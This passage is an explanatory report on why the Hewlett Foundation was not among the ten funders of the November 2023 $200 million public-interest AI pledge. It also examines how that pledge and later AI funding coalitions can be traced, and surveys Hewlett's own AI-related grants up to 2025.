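# The Hewlett Foundation and the November 2023 $200 million AI pledge

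## Who made the 2023 pledge, and why Hewlett is not on the list

The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, one of the largest private grant-makers in the United States, was not among the ten foundations that committed more than $200 million to AI in November 2023, so it had no commitment under that pledge to fulfill.

The 2023 pledge was a joint commitment by ten foundations to public-interest AI, meaning AI work that aims to serve the public rather than private profit. This work includes research, advocacy and oversight of the companies that build AI. Kamala Harris, then US Vice President, announced the pledge on 1 November 2023 while visiting London. The foundations published a joint statement the same day, listing their names and five priorities. Hewlett does not appear in that statement or in the White House's account of the announcement.

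### The London announcement

Harris had gone to Britain to give a policy speech and to attend the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting on the risks of advanced AI. On 30 October, two days before the speech, President Joe Biden had signed an executive order that gave federal agencies a long list of tasks on AI. Harris's announcements built on that order. The White House fact sheet on them, *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives*, lists four main initiatives and three smaller ones.

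Three of the four main initiatives were government actions. The Commerce Department would set up a US AI Safety Institute inside NIST, the federal standards agency, to write technical guidance and test AI models for dangerous capabilities. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies run, released draft rules on the government's own use of AI that would require agencies to assess the impact of their AI systems and give people a way to appeal harms. Harris also announced that 30 countries had joined the United States in endorsing a declaration on the responsible military use of AI.

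The smaller items were a virtual hackathon to build AI models that block fraudulent robocalls, a call for international standards on authenticating digital content, and a plan to work with the 38-country Freedom Online Coalition to draft a pledge on governments' use of AI.

The remaining main initiative was the foundations' pledge. Harris set the priorities and announced it, and the foundations supplied the money. According to the White House, the ten had "collectively committed" more than $200 million, but that wording leaves unclear how much of it was new money. They were also forming a "funders network" to coordinate further giving. Whether a foundation took part in the commitment and whether it joined the network have to be checked separately, because ten named organisations made the commitment on a particular day, while others could join the network later.

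### The ten foundations and their five priorities

The full text of the joint statement is in the MacArthur Foundation's *Philanthropies Launch New Initiative to Ensure AI Advances the Public Interest*. The ten participants are:

- the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, which a co-founder of the technology company Hewlett-Packard set up with his wife
- Democracy Fund, which supports democratic institutions in the United States
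- the Ford Foundation, which works on inequality and has an endowment of $16 billion by the Ford Foundation's own account
- the Heising-Simons Foundation, a family foundation in California
- the John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation, the Chicago foundation behind the "genius grant" fellowships
- the Kapor Foundation, which works on racial equity in the technology industry
- the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit parent of the company that makes the Firefox browser
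- Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam
- the Open Society Foundations, which the financier George Soros founded
- the Wallace Global Fund, a foundation with roots in the family of Henry A. Wallace, a US vice president in the 1940s

The White House gave the same ten names in the same order. The order is alphabetical by first word, which puts Packard near the top, under D for David. Hewlett's full name begins with William, so it would have come last, after Wallace, but both lists end with Wallace. Hewlett isn't listed under H either, where the only name is Heising-Simons.

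Harris had identified five areas of need, and the foundations adopted them as their priorities. Under each one they described the kind of work they were funding:

1. AI should protect democracy and the rights and freedoms of all people. The foundations included here their support for free elections, for work against disinformation and for rules on AI that respect people's rights.
2. People should use AI to innovate in the public interest and improve the quality of life around the world. This covered projects to help policymakers understand AI and to change how universities and schools teach computer science.
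3. Workers should thrive as AI changes their industries. The foundations wanted workers to have a say in how AI affects their jobs, and they planned to support new economic thinking on competition, trade and industrial policy.
4. AI models, and the companies that build and deploy them, should become more transparent, interpretable and accountable. The work here included holding companies to account for racial, social and economic bias, and research on monopoly in the technology industry.
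5. Countries should develop international rules and norms for AI. Grants went to policy frameworks, to research on discrimination, and to advocacy that would give civil society groups a place in the talks.

The foundations said they would align their grants with these priorities and meet with people from other sectors in the new year to review progress.

### Checking the list against the members' own announcements

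Two matching lists from the same day are good evidence, but the White House and the foundations had clearly coordinated their texts, so an error in one could have been copied into the other. The members' own announcements are a further check, because each foundation knew its partners and had a reason to name them correctly.

Seven of the ten published their own announcements. Four of these mostly repeat the joint statement and add a quotation from a senior figure. The Ford Foundation added remarks by its president, Darren Walker. The Open Society Foundations' *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative* includes a quotation from Laleh Ispahani, who ran its US arm. The Mozilla Foundation (2023) moved its own name to the front of the list and described the projects it would continue. Omidyar Network's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest*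 (2023) opens with a message from Michele Lawrence Jawando, then a senior vice president. All four list the same ten names, but because they share most of their wording, they are weaker evidence than four separate confirmations would be.

Kapor and Heising-Simons wrote more of their own text, which makes their lists more useful. The Kapor Foundation described itself as joining nine other organisations and listed all nine. The Heising-Simons announcement, *Philanthropies Launch $200 Million Initiative to Support Responsible Use and Innovation* (Cino and Perkins, 2023), also names nine partners, and says the foundation would take part through a fund for technology and society that had awarded over $3 million in 2023. Hewlett is on neither list. The MacArthur Foundation's short article, *Ten Foundations Commit to Progress on AI in the Public Interest*, gives the same count, with MacArthur "joining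 with nine other philanthropies".

The remaining members are Packard, Democracy Fund and the Wallace Global Fund. All three appear in every full list that their partners published, so their membership is not in doubt. The White House and the foundations both gave the number of members as ten, which rules out an eleventh. In the trade press, The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *10 Foundations Pool $200 Million for Efforts to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published a week after the announcement, also lists the commitment under "10 Major Grant Makers".

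### Whether Hewlett joined later

A Ford spokesperson told Beasley that the founding group was "not a closed circle of 10 foundations" and hoped to bring in more funders (*Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use*, 2023). The Kapor Foundation ended its announcement with an open invitation to like-minded funders. Hewlett could therefore have joined the funders network in 2024 or later without appearing on any list from November 2023.

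A later membership list would answer the question, but none seems to be public. Three White House documents from 2024 are the natural places to look, because in each the administration reported on its AI work or the funders who supported it.

The most promising source is the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Commitments from Across Technology Ecosystem* (16 July 2024). It covers nearly $100 million in commitments to public interest technology, a field that trains technologists for government and civil society and includes a good deal of AI work. It lists Ford, Kapor and Omidyar Network, all members of the original ten, along with the Siegel Family Endowment, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, Pivotal and the Knight Foundation, none of which took part in the 2023 pledge. Hewlett is not listed. But the White House was listing new commitments by many kinds of organisation,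 including universities and federal agencies, and did not present the funders as members of the network. The list is therefore weak evidence of whether Hewlett or Siegel belonged to it.

Ten days later, the White House published *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024), a progress report nine months after the executive order. The report refers to the July commitments but does not mention the funders network. *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), a White House review of the year published on 30 October, also omits the network. It mentions Harris's trip to Britain and the initiatives she announced there, and singles out the AI Safety Institute.

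Hewlett may have joined the network later, though there is no sign that it did. Joining later would not make it one of the ten foundations that committed the $200 million in 2023.

### Two foundations, one company name

Bill Hewlett, an engineer and entrepreneur, and his wife Flora created the Hewlett Foundation in 1966. Despite the shared name, the foundation is wholly independent of HP and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, the two companies formed when Hewlett-Packard split in 2015, and of Hewlett Packard Enterprise's corporate foundation, according to the Hewlett Foundation's *About Us*. The Hewlett family holds four seats on the foundation's board.

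The Hewlett Foundation had assets of about $13.9 billion at the end of 2024 and awarded $631 million in grants that year. It has a staff of about 130 and typically has around 3,000 active grants. Its programmes cover climate change, education, American democracy, reproductive health and the performing arts, among other fields. The ten foundations' $200 million pledge was a little under a third of what Hewlett alone gave away in 2024, so Hewlett could have afforded to take part. The November 2023 announcements don't indicate whether anyone asked it to.

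The Packard Foundation, which did take part, comes from Bill Hewlett's business partner, David Packard. The two men started their company in 1939 in Packard's garage in Palo Alto, California, with $538. When they incorporated it in 1947, they tossed a coin to decide the order of their names. In the version told in the Philanthropy Roundtable's *David Packard*, Packard won and put Hewlett first.

Each founder then set up a foundation with his wife. The Packards set up theirs in 1964, according to the Packard Foundation's *Our History*, and the Hewletts followed two years later. When David Packard died in 1996, he left most of his estate to the Packard Foundation. The bequest made it the largest single shareholder in Hewlett-Packard, according to Hewlett-Packard History's *David and Lucile Packard Foundation*. Packard is the smaller of the two foundations. Its *2025 Impact Report* lists $8.8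 billion in assets and $322 million in grants awarded in 2025. The foundations have separate money and make separate decisions, so a commitment by one does not bind the other.

People who place Hewlett among the ten are most likely confusing these two names, though this is a guess that no source confirms. The names Hewlett and Packard appeared together on calculators and printers for decades, so someone who half remembers that "the Hewlett-Packard people" backed the pledge could easily pick the wrong foundation. Even people who write about philanthropy for a living make similar mistakes. In a report published the day after the announcement, Beasley listed the "Wallace Foundation", a different organisation, as a member in place of the Wallace Global Fund.

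A closer parallel comes from Humanity AI, a $500 million effort that ten US foundations announced in October 2025. Granted AI, a website that uses AI to help people find grants, lists both Hewlett and Packard among the ten sponsors. The official list, in the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*, includes Packard and the Lumina Foundation but not Hewlett. The website lists Hewlett in Lumina's place, although an extract from the announcement further down the same page has the correct names. Packard is also on the website's list, so Hewlett was not simply substituted for Packard. It seems more likely that Hewlett was added because the two names are associated, though this too is a guess, and the case concerns a different coalition.

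In July 2026 the Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced its own programme, which aims to give $100 million through 2031 for work on AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. This may add to the confusion, since someone who first heard of Hewlett as an AI funder in 2026 might well assume that it had joined the 2023 pledge.

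## What the ten foundations promised, and whether the money can be traced

Nobody outside the ten foundations can check whether they kept the 2023 pledge, because they did not announce how much each would give or by when. Some of the $200 million, and possibly all of it, was money they had already granted or planned to grant. Several of the ten have since joined two larger funding efforts, Current AI and Humanity AI, whose money is a little easier to trace. Hewlett did not help found either.

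### How the announcements described the money

The announcements of 1 November 2023 agree on the amount but differ on whether the foundations had yet to give it. The White House said the foundations had "collectively committed" the money, which could mean either that they had already approved grants or that they were announcing plans to make grants later. The fact sheet uses the word "new" only for the giving that the funders network would coordinate afterwards.

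In their joint statement, which the Ford Foundation published in full, the ten foundations said they were "collectively contributing" the money. The present tense suggests that grants were already under way. The foundations also described their examples as "ongoing work" that built on years of investment, and they mentioned "new actions" separately from the $200 million.

Two members were more explicit. The Open Society Foundations wrote that the ten "collectively have $200 million invested in this field", and the MacArthur Foundation's article described the participants as "already investing more than $200 million". Read literally, both phrases describe a total of existing AI funding, which the ten could have announced without adding any money.

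The Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Joins Philanthropic Coalition* (2023) suggests instead that the money was future giving. It says Mozilla was joining a coalition "to invest $200 million" and that the members would focus their grants on Harris's priorities "in the coming years". The White House's summary of her speech, *In Major Speech, VP Harris Outlines Administration's Vision*, called the money an "unprecedented $200 million funding pledge", which most readers would also take to mean future giving.

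The most likely reason for the mismatch is that the ten foundations were adding up separate grant budgets. A foundation has some grants it has paid, some it has approved but not yet paid, and some it is only planning. A single total can mix all three, so each press office has to choose which tense to use when describing it. Ford's grants are even harder to count. A spokesperson told Beasley that Ford mostly gives its AI grantees general operating support over several years, which lets them decide how to spend the money. If a grantee works only partly on AI, it is unclear how much of its grant belongs in an AI total.

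Reporters also described the $200 million inconsistently. Beasley opened with a coalition that "will invest at least $200 million", but later reported that the foundations had invested that amount so far and had not said how much more they would give. The Chronicle of Philanthropy listed the pledge first among notable new grant awards and reported that the ten foundations had pooled the money. The joint statement describes foundations aligning their own grants and does not mention a pooled fund.

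The $200 million very likely included existing grants. The strongest evidence is the wording used by MacArthur and Open Society, because both were describing their own money and had little reason to make the pledge sound smaller than it was. None of the announcements gives the share that was new.

### What a check would need

An outsider would need six pieces of information to tell whether a group of funders kept its promise. The 2023 announcements provide the first and part of the fifth.

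1. The givers need names, and the ten foundations all gave theirs.
2. Each giver needs an amount. The foundations published only a joint total, so if the money fell short, nobody could tell whose share was missing. Equal shares would have been $20 million each, but the shares were probably very uneven. The fund through which Heising-Simons took part had awarded a little over $3 million in 2023.
3. There has to be a deadline. Without one, the foundations could never be late.
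4. There has to be a date from which to start counting. If grants from before November 2023 count, the ten may have met their total on the day they announced it.
5. The funders have to define what counts. The five priorities are a start, but they are broad enough to take in research on monopolies and the reform of computer science teaching.
6. Someone has to report publicly on what the funders gave. No such report on the 2023 pledge seems to exist.

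The ten foundations promised a review of sorts, a meeting planned for early 2024. There seems to be no public account of it, and the White House didn't mention the funders network in its progress reports in July and October 2024. The foundations may well have met in private, but they don't appear to have released any figures afterwards.

The AI Safety Fund shows why a definition matters. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had set up, announced the fund on 25 October 2023, a week before the pledge. The fund had more than $10 million for independent research on the safety of advanced AI models, from the four companies and four philanthropic backers: the Packard Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Packard therefore backed both the fund and the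 pledge, and Hewlett backed neither. Packard's contribution would fit the pledge's priority on making AI models more transparent and accountable, but some of the other nine foundations might not have called a fund partly paid for by AI companies public-interest AI. Packard did not say whether its share of the $200 million included this money.

### One grant under four counting rules

An outsider could in principle reconstruct the total from the grant databases that some foundations publish, but one entry shows why this is difficult. The Ford Foundation's *Core support for the Advancing Openness and Transparency in AI program* records a grant to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics, campaigners and the media. Ford approved $400,000 in August 2023, less than three months before the pledge. It added $150,000 in July 2025, the month the grant ended, bringing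 the grant to $550,000.

The subject fits the pledge well, since transparency is one of the five priorities. How much of the grant counts depends entirely on the rule:

| Counting rule | Amount that counts |
|---|---|
| Grants in force on 1 November 2023, at their value that day | $400,000 |
| Money approved after 1 November 2023 | $150,000 |
| All money for the five priorities, whenever approved | $550,000 |
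| New money only | $150,000 or nothing |

The last rule is the strictest and the hardest to apply. The original $400,000 almost certainly doesn't meet it, because Ford approved that sum before the pledge was public. The increase meets it only if Ford would not have made it without the pledge, and the database entry doesn't include Ford's reasons.

The entry gives August 2023 as the approval date of the whole $550,000 grant, so a researcher who sorted Ford's grants by that date would place all of it before the pledge, including the part that Ford added almost two years later. The researcher couldn't sort by when Ford paid the money instead, because the entry has no payment dates. It also doesn't mention the 2023 pledge. At around half a million dollars a grant, tracing $200 million would mean deciding how to count about 400 grants from ten foundations that keep their records in different ways.

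### The charge that the funders were partisan

Conservative critics were more concerned with who was giving the money than with whether it was new. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a news service, described the ten as largely liberal organisations paying to promote the Biden administration's AI agenda, and accused several of funding the suppression of conservative views online. Omidyar Network had given more than $400,000 to Accountable Tech, a group that pressed advertisers to stop spending on Twitter after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022. Democracy Fund had paid $130,000 towards a portal for flagging social media posts for removal during the 2020 election. Open Society had supported the Global Disinformation Index, a British organisation that gave the New York Post a high risk score and the New York Times a low one.

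The foundations had described their purpose differently in their joint statement. They wanted the benefits of AI to be "broadly shared" and hoped to reduce harms including threats to civil rights, workers' rights and national security. That purpose is not tied to a party. But the critics' suspicion is understandable, because the foundations adopted priorities that a serving Democratic vice president had set, and they included work against disinformation, which many American conservatives regard as a cover for censorship.

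Their evidence is narrower than their charge, though. The article covers grants only from Open Society and organisations linked to Pierre Omidyar, which leaves seven of the ten signatories unexamined, and it does not identify any grant that a foundation made because of the pledge. The wording of the $200 million pledge also matters, because if most of the money was existing funding, the foundations had chosen those projects before Harris announced her priorities, and it is hard to argue that they were paying for her agenda.

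### New commitments in July 2024

Three of the ten foundations announced specific amounts in July 2024, when the White House published its list of commitments to public interest technology. Ford was dedicating more than $20 million to the field. The Kapor Foundation was committing nearly $1.5 million to responsible AI, including grants for schools, a new university programme and fellowships in federal agencies. Omidyar Network was giving $100,000 to a centre for responsible AI at New York University.

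These sums total about $21.6 million, but they should not be counted toward the $200 million, because the White House did not connect them to the 2023 pledge and public interest technology is a much wider field than AI. The only part of Ford's $20 million that the White House described as AI work was support for academics who study AI and civil rights, and that support shared a budget of up to $1.5 million with other university projects. Ford also joined three funders from outside the 2023 group in a $7 million commitment, and the list does not make clear whether Ford's $20 million already includes its share.

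### Current AI

The first of the two larger efforts is Current AI, an international public-interest AI partnership. It launched at a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025 with $400 million in commitments. It funds open datasets, open-source tools and ways of holding AI companies to account. Kahn (2025), in *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*, reported that the partnership hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years.

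The MacArthur Foundation's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) lists all the backers. The core partners were the French government, Google, Salesforce, Ford, MacArthur, the McGovern Foundation and the AI Collaborative, which Kahn describes as part of Omidyar Network. Three of the ten 2023 signatories were therefore involved, one through an offshoot. Nine countries are listed as country partners, including Chile, Germany, Kenya and Nigeria. The supporters were four technology companies and the Norrsken Foundation, and eleven individuals are listed as "champions". Hewlett is in none of these groups, although it has been a member of a European AI fund.

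Current AI had only just begun spending by July 2026, 17 months after its launch, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI*. She drew on an interview that Current AI's chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, had given to the news site TechCrunch. Commitments stood at more than $400 million, about the same as at the launch. Stanciuc names DeepMind among the backers, but it is not a new one, because it belongs to Google, a core partner from the beginning. The French government's €100 million, roughly a quarter of the total, is the only contribution whose size is public. It is unclear how much Ford, MacArthur and the AI Collaborative each promised, or how much Current AI has paid out.

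### Humanity AI

Humanity AI is closer in form to the 2023 pledge, because its members are again ten US foundations. They plan to spend the $500 million over five years, and Omidyar Network and MacArthur co-chair the effort, according to Omidyar Network (2025). Six of the founders had signed in 2023: Ford, Kapor, MacArthur, Mozilla, Omidyar Network and Packard. The other four are the Doris Duke Foundation, the Lumina Foundation, the Mellon Foundation and the Siegel Family Endowment. Democracy Fund, Heising-Simons, Open Society and the Wallace Global Fund signed in 2023 but are not among the founders.

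According to the MacArthur Foundation, some of the money goes into a pooled fund and the rest goes to "aligned" grants. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, a non-profit that manages giving for others, runs the pooled fund for the members. Each foundation makes its aligned grants from its own budget, in areas such as education, labour and security.

The pooled fund has a clear public record. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists its first awards, from May 2026. Ten organisations, including the AI Now Institute, the Council on Foreign Relations and the Pulitzer Center, received $500,000 each, and $3 million went to a project led by the research group Data & Society on giving communities a say in how AI is used. These grants total $8 million. The remaining $10 million had no recipients yet because Humanity AI was setting it aside for an open call.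 The call opened on 10 September to US non-profits with community-led projects, and applications closed on 21 October (Humanity AI, 2026).

The $8 million is 1.6% of the $500 million. The foundations may have given far more through their aligned grants, but as with the 2023 pledge, an outsider can't tell which grants a foundation is counting. Some money may also appear in more than one total. The MacArthur Foundation says on its programme page, *Technology in the Public Interest*, that its technology grants contribute to its commitments to both Humanity AI and Current AI, but it doesn't say whether a single grant can count towards both. The Partnership on AI is a small example of how the efforts overlap. Partnership on AI (2026) announced that it was one of the ten organisations to receive $500,000 from the pooled fund, less than a year after Ford, a founder of Humanity AI, had topped up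 an earlier grant to the partnership.

Humanity AI at least has a five-year term and a starting point, since its members planned to begin their aligned grants in autumn 2025. It has not published an amount for each founder. The list of founders does not include Hewlett and was unchanged in September 2026. Humanity AI has invited other funders to join, so Hewlett could have joined later without appearing on that list.

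## What Hewlett funded on AI up to 2025

Hewlett did not join the 2023 pledge, but it was already funding some AI work. Its largest grants with AI as their stated subject were two awards totaling $5 million, made before November 2023 to a cybersecurity project at Georgetown University. The AI grants that outsiders can trace to the following two years are small where the amount is known, and several have no clear amount or date.

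### How to read the grants database

Most of the evidence comes from Hewlett's public grants database, where each grant has its own entry. A typical one is the Hewlett Foundation's *Institute for Security and Technology*, which records a $1 million grant to a think tank in Oakland, California, that links the technology industry with policymakers in Washington. It has five main fields:

| Field | This entry | Meaning |
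|---|---|---|
| Amount | $1,000,000 | The whole award, not a yearly sum |
| Program | Cyber | The part of Hewlett that made the grant |
| Date awarded | 6/6/2022 | 6 June 2022; the month comes first |
| Term | 24 months | The period that the grant covers |
| Type of support | General Support/Program | How freely the grantee can spend the money |

The last field, "General Support/Program", means that the money supports one area of the grantee's work, and the grantee decides how to use it there. A second Hewlett Foundation entry for the *Institute for Security and Technology* has the type "General Support/Organization", which covers the running of the whole think tank. A third, for $20,000 in September 2023, has the type "Project" because the money was for one specified job, a new website.

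Nearly three-quarters of the money the Hewlett Foundation awarded in 2024 was flexible, so grantees can spend it on AI even if a grant's database entry doesn't mention the subject.

The $1 million grant itself does not look like AI funding. The Institute for Security and Technology's announcement, *The Hewlett Foundation Cyber Initiative Renews Commitment* (2022), lists its Ransomware Task Force, its work on democracy and the geopolitics of technology, and the hiring of senior staff. Neither the announcement nor the database entry mentions AI. The institute described the money as support for 2022, but Hewlett's term for the grant runs to the middle of 2024, so the database is the better guide to dates.

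The database doesn't show when Hewlett paid a grant. The foundation's public tax returns list the grant expenses on its books separately from the cash it paid out in grants. For 2023, the Hewlett Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* (2025) gives about $605 million in grant expenses and $590 million in cash paid.

### The Cyber Initiative

Hewlett's AI grants to Georgetown came from the Cyber Initiative, its ten-year grant programme for cybersecurity policy. The foundation launched the programme in early 2014 with $20 million. That November it added $45 million, split equally between MIT, Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley, according to Campus Technology's *Hewlett Grants $45 Million to Berkeley, MIT, Stanford*.

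Each university used its $15 million differently. Berkeley set up a centre to study how cybersecurity problems might change over the coming years. MIT wanted to find ways to measure cyber risk because, according to its lead researcher, Daniel Weitzner, policymakers had "growing urgency, but no metrics and little science". Stanford concentrated on the governance and trustworthiness of networks. AI was marginal to these plans, and the closest any of them came to it was MIT's interest in security policy for drones and self-driving cars.

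Hewlett reasoned that governments and companies were already dealing with immediate threats, while few independent experts were working on long-term policy. It was the only big foundation in the field, according to Inside Philanthropy's *It's the One Big Foundation Taking on Cybersecurity Threats*. By the end of 2017 it had awarded $67 million. It then committed another $50 million over five years and narrowed the programme to three aims: supporting a few core institutions, training people for careers in cyber policy, and getting policy ideas to decision-makers. The database uses the first two aims as labels, and lists the Institute for Security and Technology's grant, for example, under "Core Institutions".

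The renewal took the expected ten-year total above $130 million. In March 2023 the Hewlett Foundation (2023) gave the total as $150 million, and its staff biography *Eli Sugarman* gives $160 million. The foundation doesn't explain the increases, though the first increase is about the size of a group of grants it announced in March 2023. Most of the $160 million had nothing to do with AI, so that figure doesn't measure Hewlett's AI funding.

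### The Georgetown grants

The programme began treating AI as a separate subject in November 2019, when Hewlett gave $2 million to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) for a new project called CyberAI. CSET was less than a year old and studied how new technologies affect security.

The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* dates this grant to 11 November 2019, and CSET has written that the project started in January 2020. A date of November 2024 also circulates, which would put the grant a year after the 2023 pledge, but that date is five years too late.

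Ben Buchanan, a researcher at Georgetown, was CyberAI's first leader. His team planned to study whether automation would make cyberattacks faster and more powerful, and whether AI could help defenders detect them. It also planned to examine the risk that an automated operation would cause accidental damage or escalate a conflict between states. CSET's *Hewlett Foundation Grant to Support Cutting-Edge Research* also lists the security of AI systems themselves. Attackers can sometimes make a machine learning model fail by giving it inputs designed for that purpose.

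Hewlett renewed the grant on 14 March 2022 with $3 million over 36 months, according to a later Hewlett Foundation entry for *Georgetown University*. The renewal covered how AI tools for cybersecurity might fail, other countries' work on AI and cyber operations, and how AI affects disinformation campaigns. It ran until March 2025, so Hewlett was supporting AI research when the ten foundations announced their pledge. Hewlett had decided on the renewal more than a year and a half before that announcement.

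CyberAI may not have been Hewlett's first AI grant. Granted AI's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund* lists Hewlett as a sponsor of that fund, alongside Omidyar Network, the Knight Foundation and two individual donors. The same website wrongly listed Hewlett as a sponsor of Humanity AI, so this listing is not good evidence and needs checking.

### Florida A&M and the March 2023 grants

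In March 2023, as the Cyber Initiative neared its end, Hewlett announced more than $20 million for four colleges and universities. Florida A&M University and Spelman College are historically Black institutions, Florida International University serves a large Hispanic population, and Turtle Mountain Community College is a tribal college in North Dakota. Eli Sugarman, who led the initiative at the time, called the grants a "capstone" to its efforts to bring a wider range of people into cyber policy.

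The money was for teaching and research on cybersecurity policy. Spelman planned an undergraduate minor, Turtle Mountain planned a bachelor's degree in cyber law and policy, and Florida International planned to expand its cybersecurity programme. Hewlett's announcement doesn't mention AI.

Florida A&M's share was $5 million over five years, for a new Cyber Policy Institute. The Hewlett Foundation's *FAMU* describes the institute's purpose as addressing policy questions that arise from the "digital sciences", a phrase broad enough to include AI. *FAMU Cyber Policy Institute Expands AI, Cybersecurity Initiatives with Hewlett Foundation Support* (Johnson, 2025) reported that by late 2025 the institute had taken on ten student interns to develop an AI product for businesses, was running a series of 12 one-hour public classes on AI, and was launching certificate programmes in cyber policy and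 AI.

None of this required a new AI grant from Hewlett. When FAMU described a later AI workshop, it linked its work on AI and society to the 2023 award. It's unclear how much of the $5 million has gone to AI, because the university hasn't published a breakdown.

Hewlett gave the university another $80,000 on 9 November 2023, eight days after the 2023 pledge, but the two were unrelated. The Hewlett Foundation entry for *FAMU* shows that the money was mainly to help find a leader for the institute, which still had an interim director two years later.

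### AI grants after November 2023

The clearest AI grant from this period again went to CSET. Hewlett gave it $275,000 on 26 October 2024, for 12 months, according to a third Hewlett Foundation entry for *Georgetown University*. The grant was for the whole centre rather than CyberAI. It covered AI's effects on security, including its use in the military and biotechnology, as well as the future of work and international competition over AI.

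Other grants dealt with open education, which means teaching materials that anyone can use and adapt for free. In August 2024, Hewlett gave $22,222 to Hacks/Hackers, a network of journalists and technologists, for a joint project with MIT Open Learning, the university's online education arm. According to the Hewlett Foundation's *Hacks/Hackers*, the two would collect short papers and multimedia projects on whether generative AI would help or hinder open education. MIT had its own grant for the project. MIT Open Learning's *New papers explore the challenges and opportunities of AI for open education* confirms Hewlett's support, but the amount of MIT's grant is unclear.

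Another education grant went to BCcampus, which supports colleges and universities in British Columbia. The three-year grant is partly for exploring how generative AI could improve open teaching materials. BCcampus planned to build an AI study tool to go with its collection of free textbooks and courses. Its earlier Hewlett grants came in 2015, 2018 and 2021, so this one probably dates from 2024. The grant's amount and the share for AI are unclear.

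Hewlett's support for research on AI and jobs is harder to date. MIT's Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, which the economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson direct, began with what MIT calls a "foundational gift" from Hewlett. The directors discussed the initiative's aims in an age of AI in MIT News' *3 Questions* in February 2024, but the size and date of the gift are unclear. It may be connected to one of two earlier awards:

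- In September 2021 Hewlett gave MIT $150,000 for research by Acemoglu and Autor on declining job quality among city workers without a college education. The Hewlett Foundation's *Massachusetts Institute of Technology* does not mention AI in describing it.
- In February 2022 Hewlett and Omidyar Network announced more than $40 million for academic centres that would rethink how markets and governments relate to people. MIT was one of five recipients, according to the Hewlett Foundation's *Major Philanthropies Launch Effort to Establish Multidisciplinary Centers at Leading Academic Institutions* (2022).

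Ford and Open Society planned to fund more of these centres later in 2022. Hewlett had therefore already worked on a related subject with three of the ten foundations that made the 2023 pledge without it.

Hewlett's work on American democracy shows little sign of AI funding. Its grants included support for an election data laboratory at MIT and a pilot fellowship in digital government for congressional staff at Georgetown, but AI does not appear in either grant's description.

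Hewlett uses Special Projects, a budget for one-time grants outside the main programmes, to explore possible new initiatives, so it would be a natural source of early AI funding. The Hewlett Foundation's *Special Projects* displays four grants, none of them on AI, but the staff list includes Sherry Huang, whose job title covers both Special Projects and advising the foundation's president on AI.

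### The European AI & Society Fund

Hewlett also joined the European AI & Society Fund, a pooled fund for organisations that try to influence how Europe develops and regulates AI. The Network of European Foundations (NEF) hosts the fund. *State of Play* (2025), an NEF update, lists Hewlett as one of the fund's 17 partners in November 2025. Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and Open Society, all members of the 2023 group, were also partners. The fund's 2025 budget was €4.5 million.

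Its grantees work mainly on rights and oversight. They have campaigned for legal protection against discrimination and biometric surveillance, pressed for safety measures for children who use chatbots, and fought for access to information about the AI systems that run public services. In 2025 the fund set aside €1.8 million to extend its support for 14 organisations until the end of 2027.

The European AI & Society Fund has since reported, in *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*, that 18 partners are contributing a combined €10 million over 18 months. It did not publish Hewlett's share. The partners did not all give the same amount, so an equal share, about €556,000, is a poor guide to Hewlett's contribution. Ford approved $450,000 in May 2025 for a three-year term, while a Dutch lottery foundation promised €1 million.

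The Ford Foundation's *Network of European Foundations for Innovative Cooperation* lists Ford's grant under the host's name rather than the fund's. Hewlett's database may list its contribution the same way, so a search for it should cover both names.

Sugarman, by then Hewlett's director of Special Projects, said taking part had helped the foundation understand global trends in AI and decide how Europe fitted into its "emerging AI grantmaking". Hewlett seems to have joined partly to learn about the field. The exploratory grants Hewlett announced in February 2026 were much larger than most of its earlier AI grants.

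### What the grants address

The table sorts the grants by subject. It includes Florida A&M's grant because the university later used it for AI, although AI was not part of the grant's stated purpose.

| Grant | Awarded | Amount | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgetown, CyberAI | November 2019 | $2,000,000 | Security, with some work on the safety of AI models |
| Georgetown, CyberAI renewal | March 2022 | $3,000,000 | Security, with some work on the safety of AI models |
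| Florida A&M | March 2023 | $5,000,000 | Security |
| Hacks/Hackers | August 2024 | $22,222 | Education |
| Georgetown, CSET | October 2024 | $275,000 | Security |
| BCcampus | Probably 2024 | Unclear | Education, partly on AI |
| MIT Open Learning | Unclear | Unclear | Education |
| MIT, future of work | Unclear | Unclear | Labour and the economy |
| European AI & Society Fund | By November 2025 | Not published | Rights and oversight |

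No grant in the table mainly funded research on the safety of AI models, meaning whether a model will fail or behave dangerously. CyberAI came closest with its work on weaknesses in machine learning, but it treated them as a cybersecurity problem.

The three largest grants predate November 2023. Only two of the others have a published amount and a firm date after the pledge, and they total $297,222. Hewlett awarded $631 million in 2024 alone, so even if the true total for AI grants after the pledge were ten times higher, AI would still have been a very small part of its giving.

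The table shows only a minimum, though, and the record is thinnest for the period after the pledge. Searching the database for "AI" would miss grants like Florida A&M's, where the grantee took up AI later, and couldn't show how much flexible funding went to AI. A fuller count would require checking the database against the grants in Hewlett's tax returns for each year, then asking the grantees how they spent the money.

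## What Hewlett promised in 2026, and how to check it

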